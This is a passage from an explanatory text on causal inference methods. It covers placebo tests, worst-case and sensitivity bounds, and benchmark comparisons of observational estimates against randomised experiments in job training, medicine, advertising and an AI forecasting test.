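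Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions for a useful placebo outcome. The action must not affect it, and the hidden causes that researchers are worried about must also affect it. Being hit by a car meets the first condition, since a nurse's visit is unlikely to prevent it, but fails the second. Severe illness doesn't make people more likely to be hit, so the test would probably pass even if one group were much sicker than the other. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% justified the second condition by explaining why the negative control should share the main comparison's biases.

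Placebo tests can also show that chance produces large differences more often than the standard error implies. Achen and Bartels found that beach counties in New Jersey turned against President Wilson in 1916 after a series of shark attacks, and calculated that a shift that large had a 1% probability of happening by chance. Eggers and colleagues report that Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. Fowler and Hall found a "significant" difference between coastal and inland counties in 27% of them, when 5% would be expected, and a difference larger than New Jersey's in 32%. The agency could run the same check on pairs of districts where neither had home visits.

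### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

Suppose a placebo test fails with probability p when there is a serious hidden difference, and 5% of the time when there is none. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds of a serious hidden difference by p/0.05, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − p)/0.95.

| Chance that a hidden difference makes the test fail | A failure raises the odds on one by a factor of | A pass lowers them by a factor of |
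|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 16 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 19 |

A pass is therefore as strong a piece of evidence as a failure only if the test would detect a hidden difference 95% of the time. With 500 patients in each group, the agency would detect a true gap of 12 points in earlier admissions about 99% of the time. If severity had less influence on earlier admissions and the true gap was 6 points, the agency would detect it about 59% of the time. With only 100 patients in each group, it would detect the 6-point gap about one time in six.

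Large samples don't solve the whole problem. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that two hidden differences can cancel out. If nurses favoured patients who were sicker but also had more help at home, the two groups might have had equal numbers of past admissions but faced different risks this year. The main result can also have a large bias when the placebo test has only a small one.

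A failed placebo test can also mislead, because the placebo comparison may have its own flaw. For example, clerks might look up past admissions more carefully for patients they refer to a nurse. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) therefore treats a failure as a serious concern that does not necessarily overturn the conclusion.

One remedy for weak tests is to require evidence that the bias is small. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) distinguishes a falsification test, which looks for evidence that the bias is larger than some limit, from an equivalence test, which looks for evidence that it is smaller. Suppose the agency can tolerate a placebo gap of up to 3 points and finds one of 2, with a standard error of 2.7. This result passes the usual test because the true gap could easily be zero, but it fails the equivalence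 test because the true gap could also easily be 6.

Researchers also have a reason to leave failures out. *Selective reporting of placebo tests in top economics journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2024) covers 11 journals. If no study had a hidden flaw, chance would make 2.5% of placebo tests significant in the same direction as the main result, but only 1.29% were. Real flaws should have pushed the figure above 2.5%, so some failures have probably gone unreported. The agency should therefore list its placebo tests, and the result that would count as a failure, before running any of them.

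### Using a failed test to correct the estimate

If the visited patients' earlier admission rate was 12 points higher than other patients', the agency might assume that their return rate would also have been 12 points higher without visits. Instead it was 6 points lower, so visits appear to have cut it by 18 points. That is the correct effect for the visited patients, who were mostly severe cases and so benefited more from visits.

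But the correction works only because severity affects past and future admissions equally in this example. If 30% instead of 40% of severe patients had an earlier admission, and the figure for mild patients stayed at 20%, the placebo gap would be 6 points and the corrected effect would be 12. Penning de Vries and Groenwold think the assumption that the two biases are equal is generally unrealistic. They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better with weaker assumptions that give a range instead of a single answer.

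### The range without any assumptions

If nobody had got a visit, the return rate would have been between 12% and 62%. The agency knows that 120 of the 500 unvisited patients returned, but not how many of the 500 visited patients would have returned without their visits. The rate is 120/1,000 if none of them would have, and 620/1,000 if all of them would have. The concept's 30% and the sceptic's 15% both lie in this range.

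If a visit never causes a return, the 90 patients who returned despite a visit would also have returned without one. The lowest possible rate is therefore 210/1,000, or 21%, and the range is 21% to 62%. This refutes the sceptic's estimate of 15%, since chance typically shifts the 21% by only about 1.3 points, but the sceptic can revise the estimate to 21% and still maintain that visits do nothing.

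Without any assumptions, the same reasoning puts the return rate if everybody got a visit between 9% and 59%. The effect of visits could then be anything from a 53-point benefit to a 47-point harm. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) notes that without further assumptions, such a range always includes zero.

### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

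Between assuming nothing and assuming that no confounder is missing, staff can assume a limit on how much the missing ones matter. The usual way to do this is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. It compares each patient's odds of a visit given everything that influenced the decision with her odds given only what is in the records. For some number G of at least 1, it assumes that

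1/G ≤ (odds given everything) / (odds given the records) ≤ G.

Because severity wasn't recorded, every patient appears to have had even odds of a visit, so the true odds lie between 1/G and G. An unvisited patient's correct weight is 1 divided by her chance of not getting a visit, which equals 1 plus her odds of a visit, so her weight lies between 1 + 1/G and 1 + G. The weights of the 500 unvisited patients must total 1,000, because together they represent all 1,000 patients.

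At G = 1.5, each weight lies between 1.67 and 2.5. The highest possible return rate is 30%, which occurs when each of the 120 patients who returned has a weight of 2.5, for a total of 300. The other 380 then share the remaining 700, or 1.84 each, which is within the limits. The lowest possible rate is 20%, when each of the 120 has a weight of 1.67.

At G = 4, the limits are 1.25 and 5. The 120 patients can't all have a weight of 5, because the other 380 need at least 1.25 each, or 475 in total. That leaves 525 for the 120, so the highest rate is 52.5%.

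| G | Possible weights | Return rate without visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 2 | 24% |
| 1.2 | 1.83 to 2.2 | 22% to 26.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 20% to 30% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 18% to 36% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 15% to 52.5% |
| No limit | 1 or more | 12% to 62% |

The concept's 30% is possible only if G is at least 1.5, and the sceptic's 15% only if G is at least 4. The true value of G is 4, because nurses visited 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. These records therefore can't rule out either account. Even at G = 1.33, the 6-point benefit in the raw figures could disappear, because the return rate could be 21% with or without visits.

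The upper limit of 52.5% is so far above the true 30% because the model limits only how strongly hidden factors influence visits, not how strongly they predict returns. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) credits Robins with the point that the hidden factor can be the patient's own potential outcome, as if nurses could partly foresee who would return. Severity predicts returns much less well, since it only doubles a patient's risk.

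The requirement that the weights total 1,000 also affects the range. An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya leaves it out and would give a range of 17.4% to 32.1% at G = 1.5. If the records include age, the weighted unvisited patients must also have the same mix of ages as all 1,000. Dorn and Guo show how to satisfy every such requirement at once, which gives the narrowest range that the data and the chosen G allow, called the sharp range. In one of their examples, a recorded trait strongly predicts the outcome. At G = 2 the sharp range is 0.27 either side of zero, while the older method's range is at least three times as wide if the trait's standard deviation is 3, so the older method could make a sound result look fragile.

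The model is less suitable for some other outcomes, such as the cost of care. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) explains that the model treats one group's missing outcomes as a reweighted version of the other group's recorded ones. If some visited patients would have had larger bills without the visit than any unvisited patient had, no reweighting could reproduce those bills.

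### Choosing a plausible G

Staff can judge G by comparing hidden factors with recorded ones. Suppose last year's records listed age, and nurses visited 60% of patients over 80 and 40% of the rest. If the two groups were the same size, knowing a patient's age changed her odds of a visit from 1 to 1.5 if she was over 80, or to 1/1.5 if she was not. A hidden factor as influential as age would mean a G of 1.5. When the records contain several factors, staff can leave out one at a time and see how far each patient's odds move.

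This comparison helps only if the hidden factor is no more influential than the recorded ones. If age had changed the odds by a factor of 1.3, staff who set G at 1.3 would get a range of 21.2% to 27.6%, which excludes the true 30%. They should also ask the nurses which patients they visited. If a nurse recalls visiting about four in five of the sickest patients and one in five of the others, that implies a G of 4.

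A single unusual kind of patient can also determine G for everybody, so some critics call the model too pessimistic. If nurses hardly ever skipped patients with one rare condition, G might have to be 20, and the range would be 12.6% to 60.1%, almost as wide as with no assumptions. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) proposes limiting the average influence of hidden factors instead of the largest. But staff would then have to judge that average across patients whose hidden traits they can't see.

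### Choosing a policy when something may be hidden

The same method gives a range for a whole policy. For each kind of patient x and each action a, let Q⁺(a, x) be the highest return rate that G allows. The policy's worst possible return rate is then

V⁺(π) = average over patients of Σₐ π(a | x) × Q⁺(a, x).

At G = 1.2, visiting everyone would give a return rate of at most 19.8%. The rate under the staff's own choices was 21%, so visiting everyone would be an improvement even in the worst case, leaving chance error aside. At G = 1.5, the worst case is 22.5%, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

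Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive sharp bounds of this kind for any number of separate actions and search for the policy with the best worst case. They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes, and set G to its true value. The table shows how much better the learned policies did than choosing at random:

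| True G | Doubly robust method that ignores hidden confounders | Sharp worst-case method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Guarding against hidden confounders made the policy slightly worse when the confounders were weak and much better when they were strong. G did not need to be exact. When its true value was 7, the method still beat the standard one even with its own G set to 100, which amounts to assuming almost nothing. A very wide range can therefore still help in choosing between policies, because one policy may have a better worst case than another.

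Hess and colleagues also used a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke. They created a hidden confounder by removing some patients according to their treatment and blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure readings. Their method found the best treatment policy of those they compared, and did best with G set to 24. But they needed the trial's randomised data to see that 24 worked best, and an agency with only ordinary records would have to choose G without such data.

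### How sequences widen the range

If nurses decide every morning whether to visit, hidden factors can influence each decision. If the recorded odds of a visit are even each morning, a G of 1.5 lets the weights of two patients with identical records differ by a factor of up to 1.5 after one decision and up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, after ten. A G of 1.2 still allows a factor of about 6 after ten decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) concludes that evaluation over several steps is "almost always unreliable" under this kind of limit, because the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

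*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple example of how this happens. A robot learns from an expert who walks along a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. The expert steps forward only when the wind is safe, but the records don't include the wind. Every recorded step forward succeeded, so the robot learns that stepping forward is safe. If the wind is safe 90% of the time, and we assume nothing about the moments when the expert waited, a step forward is safe between 90% and 100% of the time. The chance of getting through ten steps is then between 35% (0.9¹⁰) and 100%. The lower figure is correct here, because a robot that can't feel the wind would fall in 65% of the time.

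Researchers narrow these ranges by assuming more about the hidden factors or the process. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) assumes that hidden factors are new at each step, and obtains tighter limits by using expert knowledge of how patients' conditions change. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives sharp limits for sequences of decisions that continue indefinitely.

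Claims about a single patient's history are even harder to check. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) report in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that the possible probabilities often range from 0 to 1 unless researchers add assumptions. One of their assumptions is that observing an outcome in the real history cannot make that outcome less likely in the imagined one.

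### Can such wide ranges settle anything?

The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case ranges in 1953 for surveys with missing answers. He gave them up because they were often too conservative to be useful, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts. The agency might likewise find a range that runs from a large benefit to a large harm too wide to be useful.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. Readers can then see which assumption a conclusion depends on:

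| Assumption | Return rate without visits | Return rate with visits for all | Reduction due to visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 62% | 9% to 59% | −47 to 53 points |
| Visits never cause a return | 21% to 62% | 9% to 21% | 0 to 53 points |
| G is at most 4 | 15% to 52.5% | 11.3% to 45% | −30 to 41 points |
| G is at most 1.5 | 20% to 30% | 15% to 22.5% | −2.5 to 15 points |
| Nurses favoured patients at higher risk | 24% to 62% | 9% to 18% | 6 to 53 points |

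The last row assumes that, given the same care, the visited patients would have returned at least as often as the unvisited patients. Without visits, at least 24% of the visited patients would have returned, because 24% of the unvisited patients did. With visits, at most 18% of the unvisited patients would have returned, because 18% of the visited patients did. The smallest possible benefit is therefore the 6-point gap in the raw figures. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that an assumption of this kind can rule out zero effect, which a worst-case range never does.

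The agency had decided that visits were worth the nurses' time if they prevented at least 5 returns per 100 patients. The 6-point minimum under this assumption would meet that threshold, but with 1,000 patients its standard error is about 2.6 points, so the agency would need more records to be confident of it.

Staff can also ask the nurses whether they favoured sicker patients. The failed placebo test on earlier admissions suggests that they did. *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026) combines the two kinds of check in a similar way for studies of disease in different neighbourhoods. It uses a recorded factor to limit the size of the hidden bias, then a negative control to rule out values with the wrong sign. If the two conflict, at least one assumption is wrong.

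If the range is still too wide, the agency can try to recover the missing information. Staff could pull the paper notes for 100 visited and 100 unvisited patients, hide what happened after discharge, and ask a doctor to grade how ill each patient was on leaving hospital. If 80 of the visited patients and 20 of the unvisited patients were severely ill, severity changed the odds of a visit by a factor of 4. The doctor could then grade the remaining 800, and the agency could calculate the correct weights.

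## How the methods do where the true answer is known

The return rates for the agency's fragile patients are invented, so we can easily tell which analysis gets them right. With real records, nobody knows the right answer unless someone has also run an experiment on the same question. Researchers have found such cases in job training, medicine and advertising. They estimated the effect from ordinary records alone, then compared that estimate with the experiment's result.

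### Job training

In the 1970s the American programme National Supported Work provided up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and school dropouts. It chose at random who got the training and who went into a control group. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether the statistical methods of the time could recover the experiment's result without that control group. He replaced it with people from national surveys.

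LaLonde mostly failed to reproduce the experiment's results using the survey groups. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) recounts that, in the experiment, training raised 1978 earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde's estimates with the survey groups varied widely, and many were large and negative, which would mean that training had lowered earnings. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with about $3,000 for the men in the programme.

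In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They recovered LaLonde's data on men from old tapes and kept the 185 trainees whose 1974 earnings were on record. The experiment gives an effect of $1,794 for these men. Dehejia and Wahba compared the trainees only with survey members who resembled them, and came close to that figure.

Imbens and Xu applied old and new methods to the same men. They ran each method twice, first on everybody and then after trimming (dropping people with no close counterpart in the other group).

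| Survey used for comparison | Trainees | Result of the experiment | Estimates from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, everybody | 185 | $1,794 | All positive, but of varying size |
| Current Population Survey, trimmed | 164 | $1,911 | Close together, around the right answer |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, everybody | 185 | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, trimmed | 80 | $306 | Close together, all negative |

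Even the worst of these is much better than comparing plain averages, which would suggest that training cost the men $8,497 a year with the first survey and $15,204 with the second. Trimming made the methods agree, so the choice between them mattered much less. But with the second survey they all showed a loss, while the experiment had found a small gain. The samples were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

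Trimming also changed which trainees the result applied to. The second benchmark fell from $1,794 to $306 because it now covered only the 80 trainees who resembled somebody in the survey. Likewise, an agency that drops patients without counterparts will get an estimate only for the patients who remain. Trimming often reduces precision less than people expect. Cutting the first survey's 15,922 men to 185 would raise the standard error by only about 40% if earnings varied equally in both groups, because the number of trainees was already the main limit on precision.

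Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test on earnings in 1975, before the training began. With both surveys, every method found a large negative "effect", even after trimming. The first survey's answer may have been right partly by luck, and without the experiment, a researcher would have had no good reason to believe it over the second's. In LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974, most of the modern estimates are negative. Many of the estimates for women are close to the experiment's, but their standard errors are often large. A placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975 also failed.

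An AI-taught concept predicts who will benefit, so the results for different kinds of trainee matter even more. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training for men with each trainee's age, schooling and work history. In the experiment, the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full first survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to have lost money, although the same method got the average almost exactly right. Trimming made the two sets of estimates roughly agree, but the survey's were still much more spread out. An agency could therefore measure the average effect of home visits correctly and still be badly wrong about whether fragile patients benefit more than others.

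### Medicine

Medicine offers many more comparisons, because drug companies run trials to win approval and insurers keep records of who took which drug afterwards. In 2023, Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* reported on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce the results of 32 trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team planned a database study with the same kinds of patients, drugs, outcomes and follow-up, and registered the plan before looking at how patients on each drug had fared. It then used more than 100 characteristics to match people starting one drug with similar people starting the other.

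The results are mostly hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio was 0.87, meaning that heart attacks and similar events occurred 13% less often with the drug. The raw claims data gave 0.57, a much larger apparent benefit, and matching brought the ratio to 0.82.

Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. It was 0.93 in the 16 trials whose design Wang and Schneeweiss judged they had reproduced closely, and 0.53 in the other 16. They made this division after seeing the results, and leaving out one or two unusual trials could change the overall correlation to anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

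Database estimates can correlate highly with trial results and still differ from them. If every database estimate were twice as large as the trial's, the correlation would still be perfect. On average the database estimates were neither too high nor too low, but an individual estimate could be off by a factor of almost 1.5. A drug that cut heart attacks by 15% in its trial might have appeared in the database to cut them by 42%, or to raise them by 24%.

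Some of this is chance error in the trials. If a database study had no bias and was exactly as precise as the trial, its estimate would fall within the trial's 95% confidence interval about 83% of the time. The actual figure was 66%. A second measure allows for chance in both studies. Unbiased methods should pass it 95% of the time, but the actual rate was 75%. The methods therefore did worse than chance alone would explain, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

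When a database study and a trial disagree, it is sometimes hard to tell which was wrong. Two trials of the same drug for blood clots, EINSTEIN DVT and EINSTEIN PE, gave hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12. The corresponding database studies gave 0.75 and 0.67. The second database study counts as a failure, although its result is close to that of EINSTEIN DVT.

Wang and Schneeweiss also checked 35 outcomes for which the drugs' effects were already well known, and 29 came out as expected. In five of the other six, the main result still agreed strongly with the trial. A failed check did not always mean the answer was wrong, as was also true of the first survey of job trainees.

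For two trials, the team registered its plan and produced its estimates before each trial's results were public. It estimated hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the trial results were 0.98 and 1.28. This is better evidence than matching results that were already known. But the second trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any plausible guess would have counted as a success.

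A broader review was less favourable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and database studies and found a correlation of 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 pairs with more closely matched designs. (Earlier citations may give 107 pairs and 0.59, the figures before a correction in July 2026.) The review covers more diseases and kinds of record than RCT-DUPLICATE, whose team chose trials that looked feasible to reproduce.

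### Advertising

Facebook lets advertisers run experiments in which a randomly chosen control group never sees their ad. Only some of the other users see it, because not everybody opens the site and the ad does not win every slot. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used these experiments for a very large test. They set aside the control group, compared the remaining users who had seen the ad with those who had not, and checked whether the result matched the experiment's.

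They did this for 663 comparisons between a treated group and a control group. The typical experiment included about 7.4 million users, and the researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including interests, past purchases and Facebook's prediction of whether they would respond to the ad. The better of their two methods used these facts to predict both who would see the ad and who would buy, then combined the predictions much as a doubly robust estimate does. They measured the effect as "lift", the percentage by which the ad raised the share of people taking some action.

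| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Median lift from the better method | Its median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 57 points |

The typical error was several times as large as the typical effect. In three-quarters of cases, the estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance could easily explain. The adjustments improved on a raw comparison about four times in five, but removed at least 80% of its bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of action.

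Gordon and colleagues call this failure more of a data problem than a model problem, and I think they are right. Whenever Facebook has room for an ad, it holds an automatic auction. The winner depends partly on who else is bidding at that moment and on Facebook's latest prediction about the user. Facebook does not keep most of this information, so even its own records could not fully correct for how its system chose who saw each ad. People who spend more time online also see more ads and buy more things, whether or not the ads work.

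The methods did better when a campaign sought new customers instead of people who had already visited the advertiser's site, and when fewer people would have bought the product without the ads. The average error was still high even then. The published version of *Close Enough?* discloses that all three researchers were employed by Facebook or its parent company, two of them for three hours a week to get access to the data.

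### Forecasts of what the alternative would have led to

People often judge an untaken action without any statistical method, by asking someone knowledgeable what would have happened. For example, an analyst reviewing a mistake may conclude that double-checking the assumptions would have prevented it, but nobody can rerun events to find out. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme to test such judgements. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, the programme aimed to find and evaluate systematic ways of judging what would have happened in different circumstances.

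FOCUS had hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations because the organisers could run the alternative there. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock, who studied how experts defend their beliefs about history, entered an IARPA tournament of this kind with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. IARPA states that the programme helped analysts give correct answers, but its summary includes no accuracy figures, so it gives little reason to trust one forecasting technique over another.

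ForecastBench-Sim, the strategy-game test that copies a saved game and plays both versions forward, has published scores. Each AI model reads a report on the state of several civilisations at turn 60, then forecasts events up to turn 270. In one set of tests, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government to a republic. In another, they added 500 gold to its treasury. They scored two forecasts from each model against what happened in the altered game, one made without knowing about the change and one made after being told.

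All nine models in the main comparison did better when they knew. The average gain was 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. For yes-or-no questions, the score is the average squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On ordinary forecasts with no intervention, the nine models' average scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. The best model therefore did only a little better than always answering 50%, and the worst did clearly worse.

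The gain shows that information about a change improved the models' predictions of the altered game, but not that they predicted the size of the effect accurately. A model might correctly predict that a republic founds more cities and still predict twice as many extra cities as appear.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether models were reacting only to the word "if". When they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, its score stayed about the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169 (lower is better). When the condition was the change to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. Opus 4.5 therefore reacted to the content of the change, not just the wording, but did not forecast its consequences well.

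Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations, too small to support firm conclusions. The game is simplified, its rules never change, and the computer-controlled opponents do not adapt as people would. Each forecast is also scored against a single run, so luck affects the result, and they suggest running the game many times from the same start. Their pilot with ten human participants found no advantage over spreading the probability evenly across the possible answers. The nine models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But a high score would still be evidence only about this game, so an agency would need a separate test before trusting a model's forecasts about unvisited patients.

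### What went with success

Overlap was necessary for accurate estimates but did not guarantee them. In the job-training data, restoring overlap made the methods produce similar estimates, but these were sometimes wrong. Estimates from Facebook's records were also poor, even though the records appear to have had plenty of overlap, since two similar users may see different ads only because one scrolled further.

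The methods did better when the records contained the reasons for each choice, or when those reasons had little to do with the outcome. Two-thirds of the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE compared one active treatment with another. Doctors often choose between two drugs for the same condition, so patients taking either one are fairly similar. When a trial used a placebo, the team had to substitute a drug from the insurance claims that should not affect the outcome. In three diabetes trials, the substitute was a much cheaper class of medicine, and the claims contain little information about patients' income. In one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the new drug made no difference, with a hazard ratio of 1.00, but the database study found 0.81, probably in part because wealthier patients took the newer drug.

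The agency could compare patients who got a visit with patients who got a phone call because the nurse's car had broken down. Both groups would include people staff thought needed attention. But the comparison would measure the effect of a visit compared with a call, so the agency still wouldn't know what happens to patients who get neither.

The third condition is a close match between the question and the data. IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, had patients stop their usual medicines when they joined. It found a ratio of 0.85 in favour of the new treatment, while the claims data gave 1.13 against it. People in ordinary care seldom stop their medicines on the day they start a new one, so the two studies partly measured different effects. Confounding may also have contributed to the gap.

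Timing is an easy part of the match to get wrong. Suppose home visits do nothing, and 200 of 1,000 fragile patients return to hospital within 30 days, 50 of them before a nurse could have reached them. Nurses visit half of the remaining 950:

| | Patients | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | 475 | 75 (15.8%) |
| Not visited | 525 | 125 (23.8%) |

Visits appear to prevent 8 returns per 100 patients only because every patient who returned early counts as unvisited. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, since the visited patients could not have returned before their visit. The remedy is to start follow-up on the same day for everyone, for example by comparing each visited patient with unvisited patients who were still at home on the morning of the visit. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that matched the IDEAL trial's mortality result when researchers started follow-up at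 the right time. Traditional analyses that introduced time-related biases reversed the result.

These conditions are only a rough guide to any one study. In the review of 106 pairs, the best combination of design features accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well the two results agreed. Satisfying all three conditions improves an agency's odds of a correct estimate but doesn't guarantee one.

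### Why these records may be too kind

A benchmark needs an experiment, and people run experiments mainly on actions that are well defined, acceptable to randomise and quick to show results. There is no trial against which to check an estimate of the effect of closing a hospital, for example. Of the 106 medical pairs, 93% concerned drugs. The reviewers excluded educational, behavioural and policy programmes because these are hard to standardise and measure. A home visit is more like those programmes than like a drug, so the medical results may overstate how well the agency's estimates would do.

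Researchers usually know the answer in advance as well. Every comparison in the 2026 review was made after its trial was published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration. Researchers may look harder for mistakes when their result is far from the trial's than when it is close. Failures may also go unpublished. Suppose 60 of 100 comparisons agree with their trials. If researchers publish 90% of the successes and half the failures, readers will see 54 successes and 20 failures, an apparent success rate of 73%.

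The review cites earlier work by Hemkens and others on 16 database studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies exaggerated the treatments' effects on mortality by a factor of about 1.3. The researchers were not trying to copy a trial's design, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but they also had no trial result to aim for.

Most methodological studies that use the job-training data pair Dehejia and Wahba's trainees with the first survey. Imbens and Xu found that methods recover the experiment's result with this combination but fail in several closely related samples. They suspect that this unusual success has given researchers false confidence.

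### Testing a method before using it on a concept

The agency can copy the Facebook design on a small scale. Suppose nurses are scarce, and a draw puts 1,000 fragile patients in a group that gets no visits. Staff choose as usual among another 1,000 and visit 500 of them, mostly severe cases. Of the patients in the first group, 300 return to hospital, compared with 210 in the second. As with the lottery for home visits, dividing the gap in returns (9 percentage points) by the gap in visits (50 points) gives the effect on the visited patients, which is an 18-point fall in their return rate.

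An analyst who has not seen the first group now tries to get the same figure from the second. If these patients are like the ones in the agency's old records, the results will be:

| Source of the estimate | Effect on visited patients |
|---|---|
| Draw | −18 points |
| Staff-chosen group, with severity recorded | −18 points |
| Staff-chosen group, with severity missing | −6 points |

The test would expose the missing severity records. It may also reveal a missing factor that nobody had thought of, because the estimate will be wrong whichever factor is missing.

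A close match with the true answer can be partly due to chance. The 12-point error in the last row has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is probably real. The perfect match in the row above has a standard error of about 6 points, so the method could easily have a true error of 10 points. To reduce that standard error to about 2.5 points, the agency would need roughly six times as many patients. It should also set the largest acceptable error beforehand and use an equivalence test.

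RCT-DUPLICATE offers a good order of work. The analyst first writes down the full claim, including the day follow-up starts. Without looking at results by group, she checks that she can measure each part of the claim from the records and that there are enough similar patients. She then files the full analysis plan and runs the analysis, while a colleague holds the hidden group's results. If the first attempt fails, she may improve the method, but she must test the new version on a different experiment, because if she tries twenty versions on one benchmark, at least one will probably match by luck.

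The agency should run the test separately for fragile patients and for others, since the job-training methods could get an average right and the differences between people wrong. It also needs benchmarks that resemble the claim, because success with reminder letters, which a computer sends to everybody over 70, is weak evidence about visits that nurses choose to make. Several different tests are better than one, although a method that fails a quarter of the time could still pass ten out of ten.
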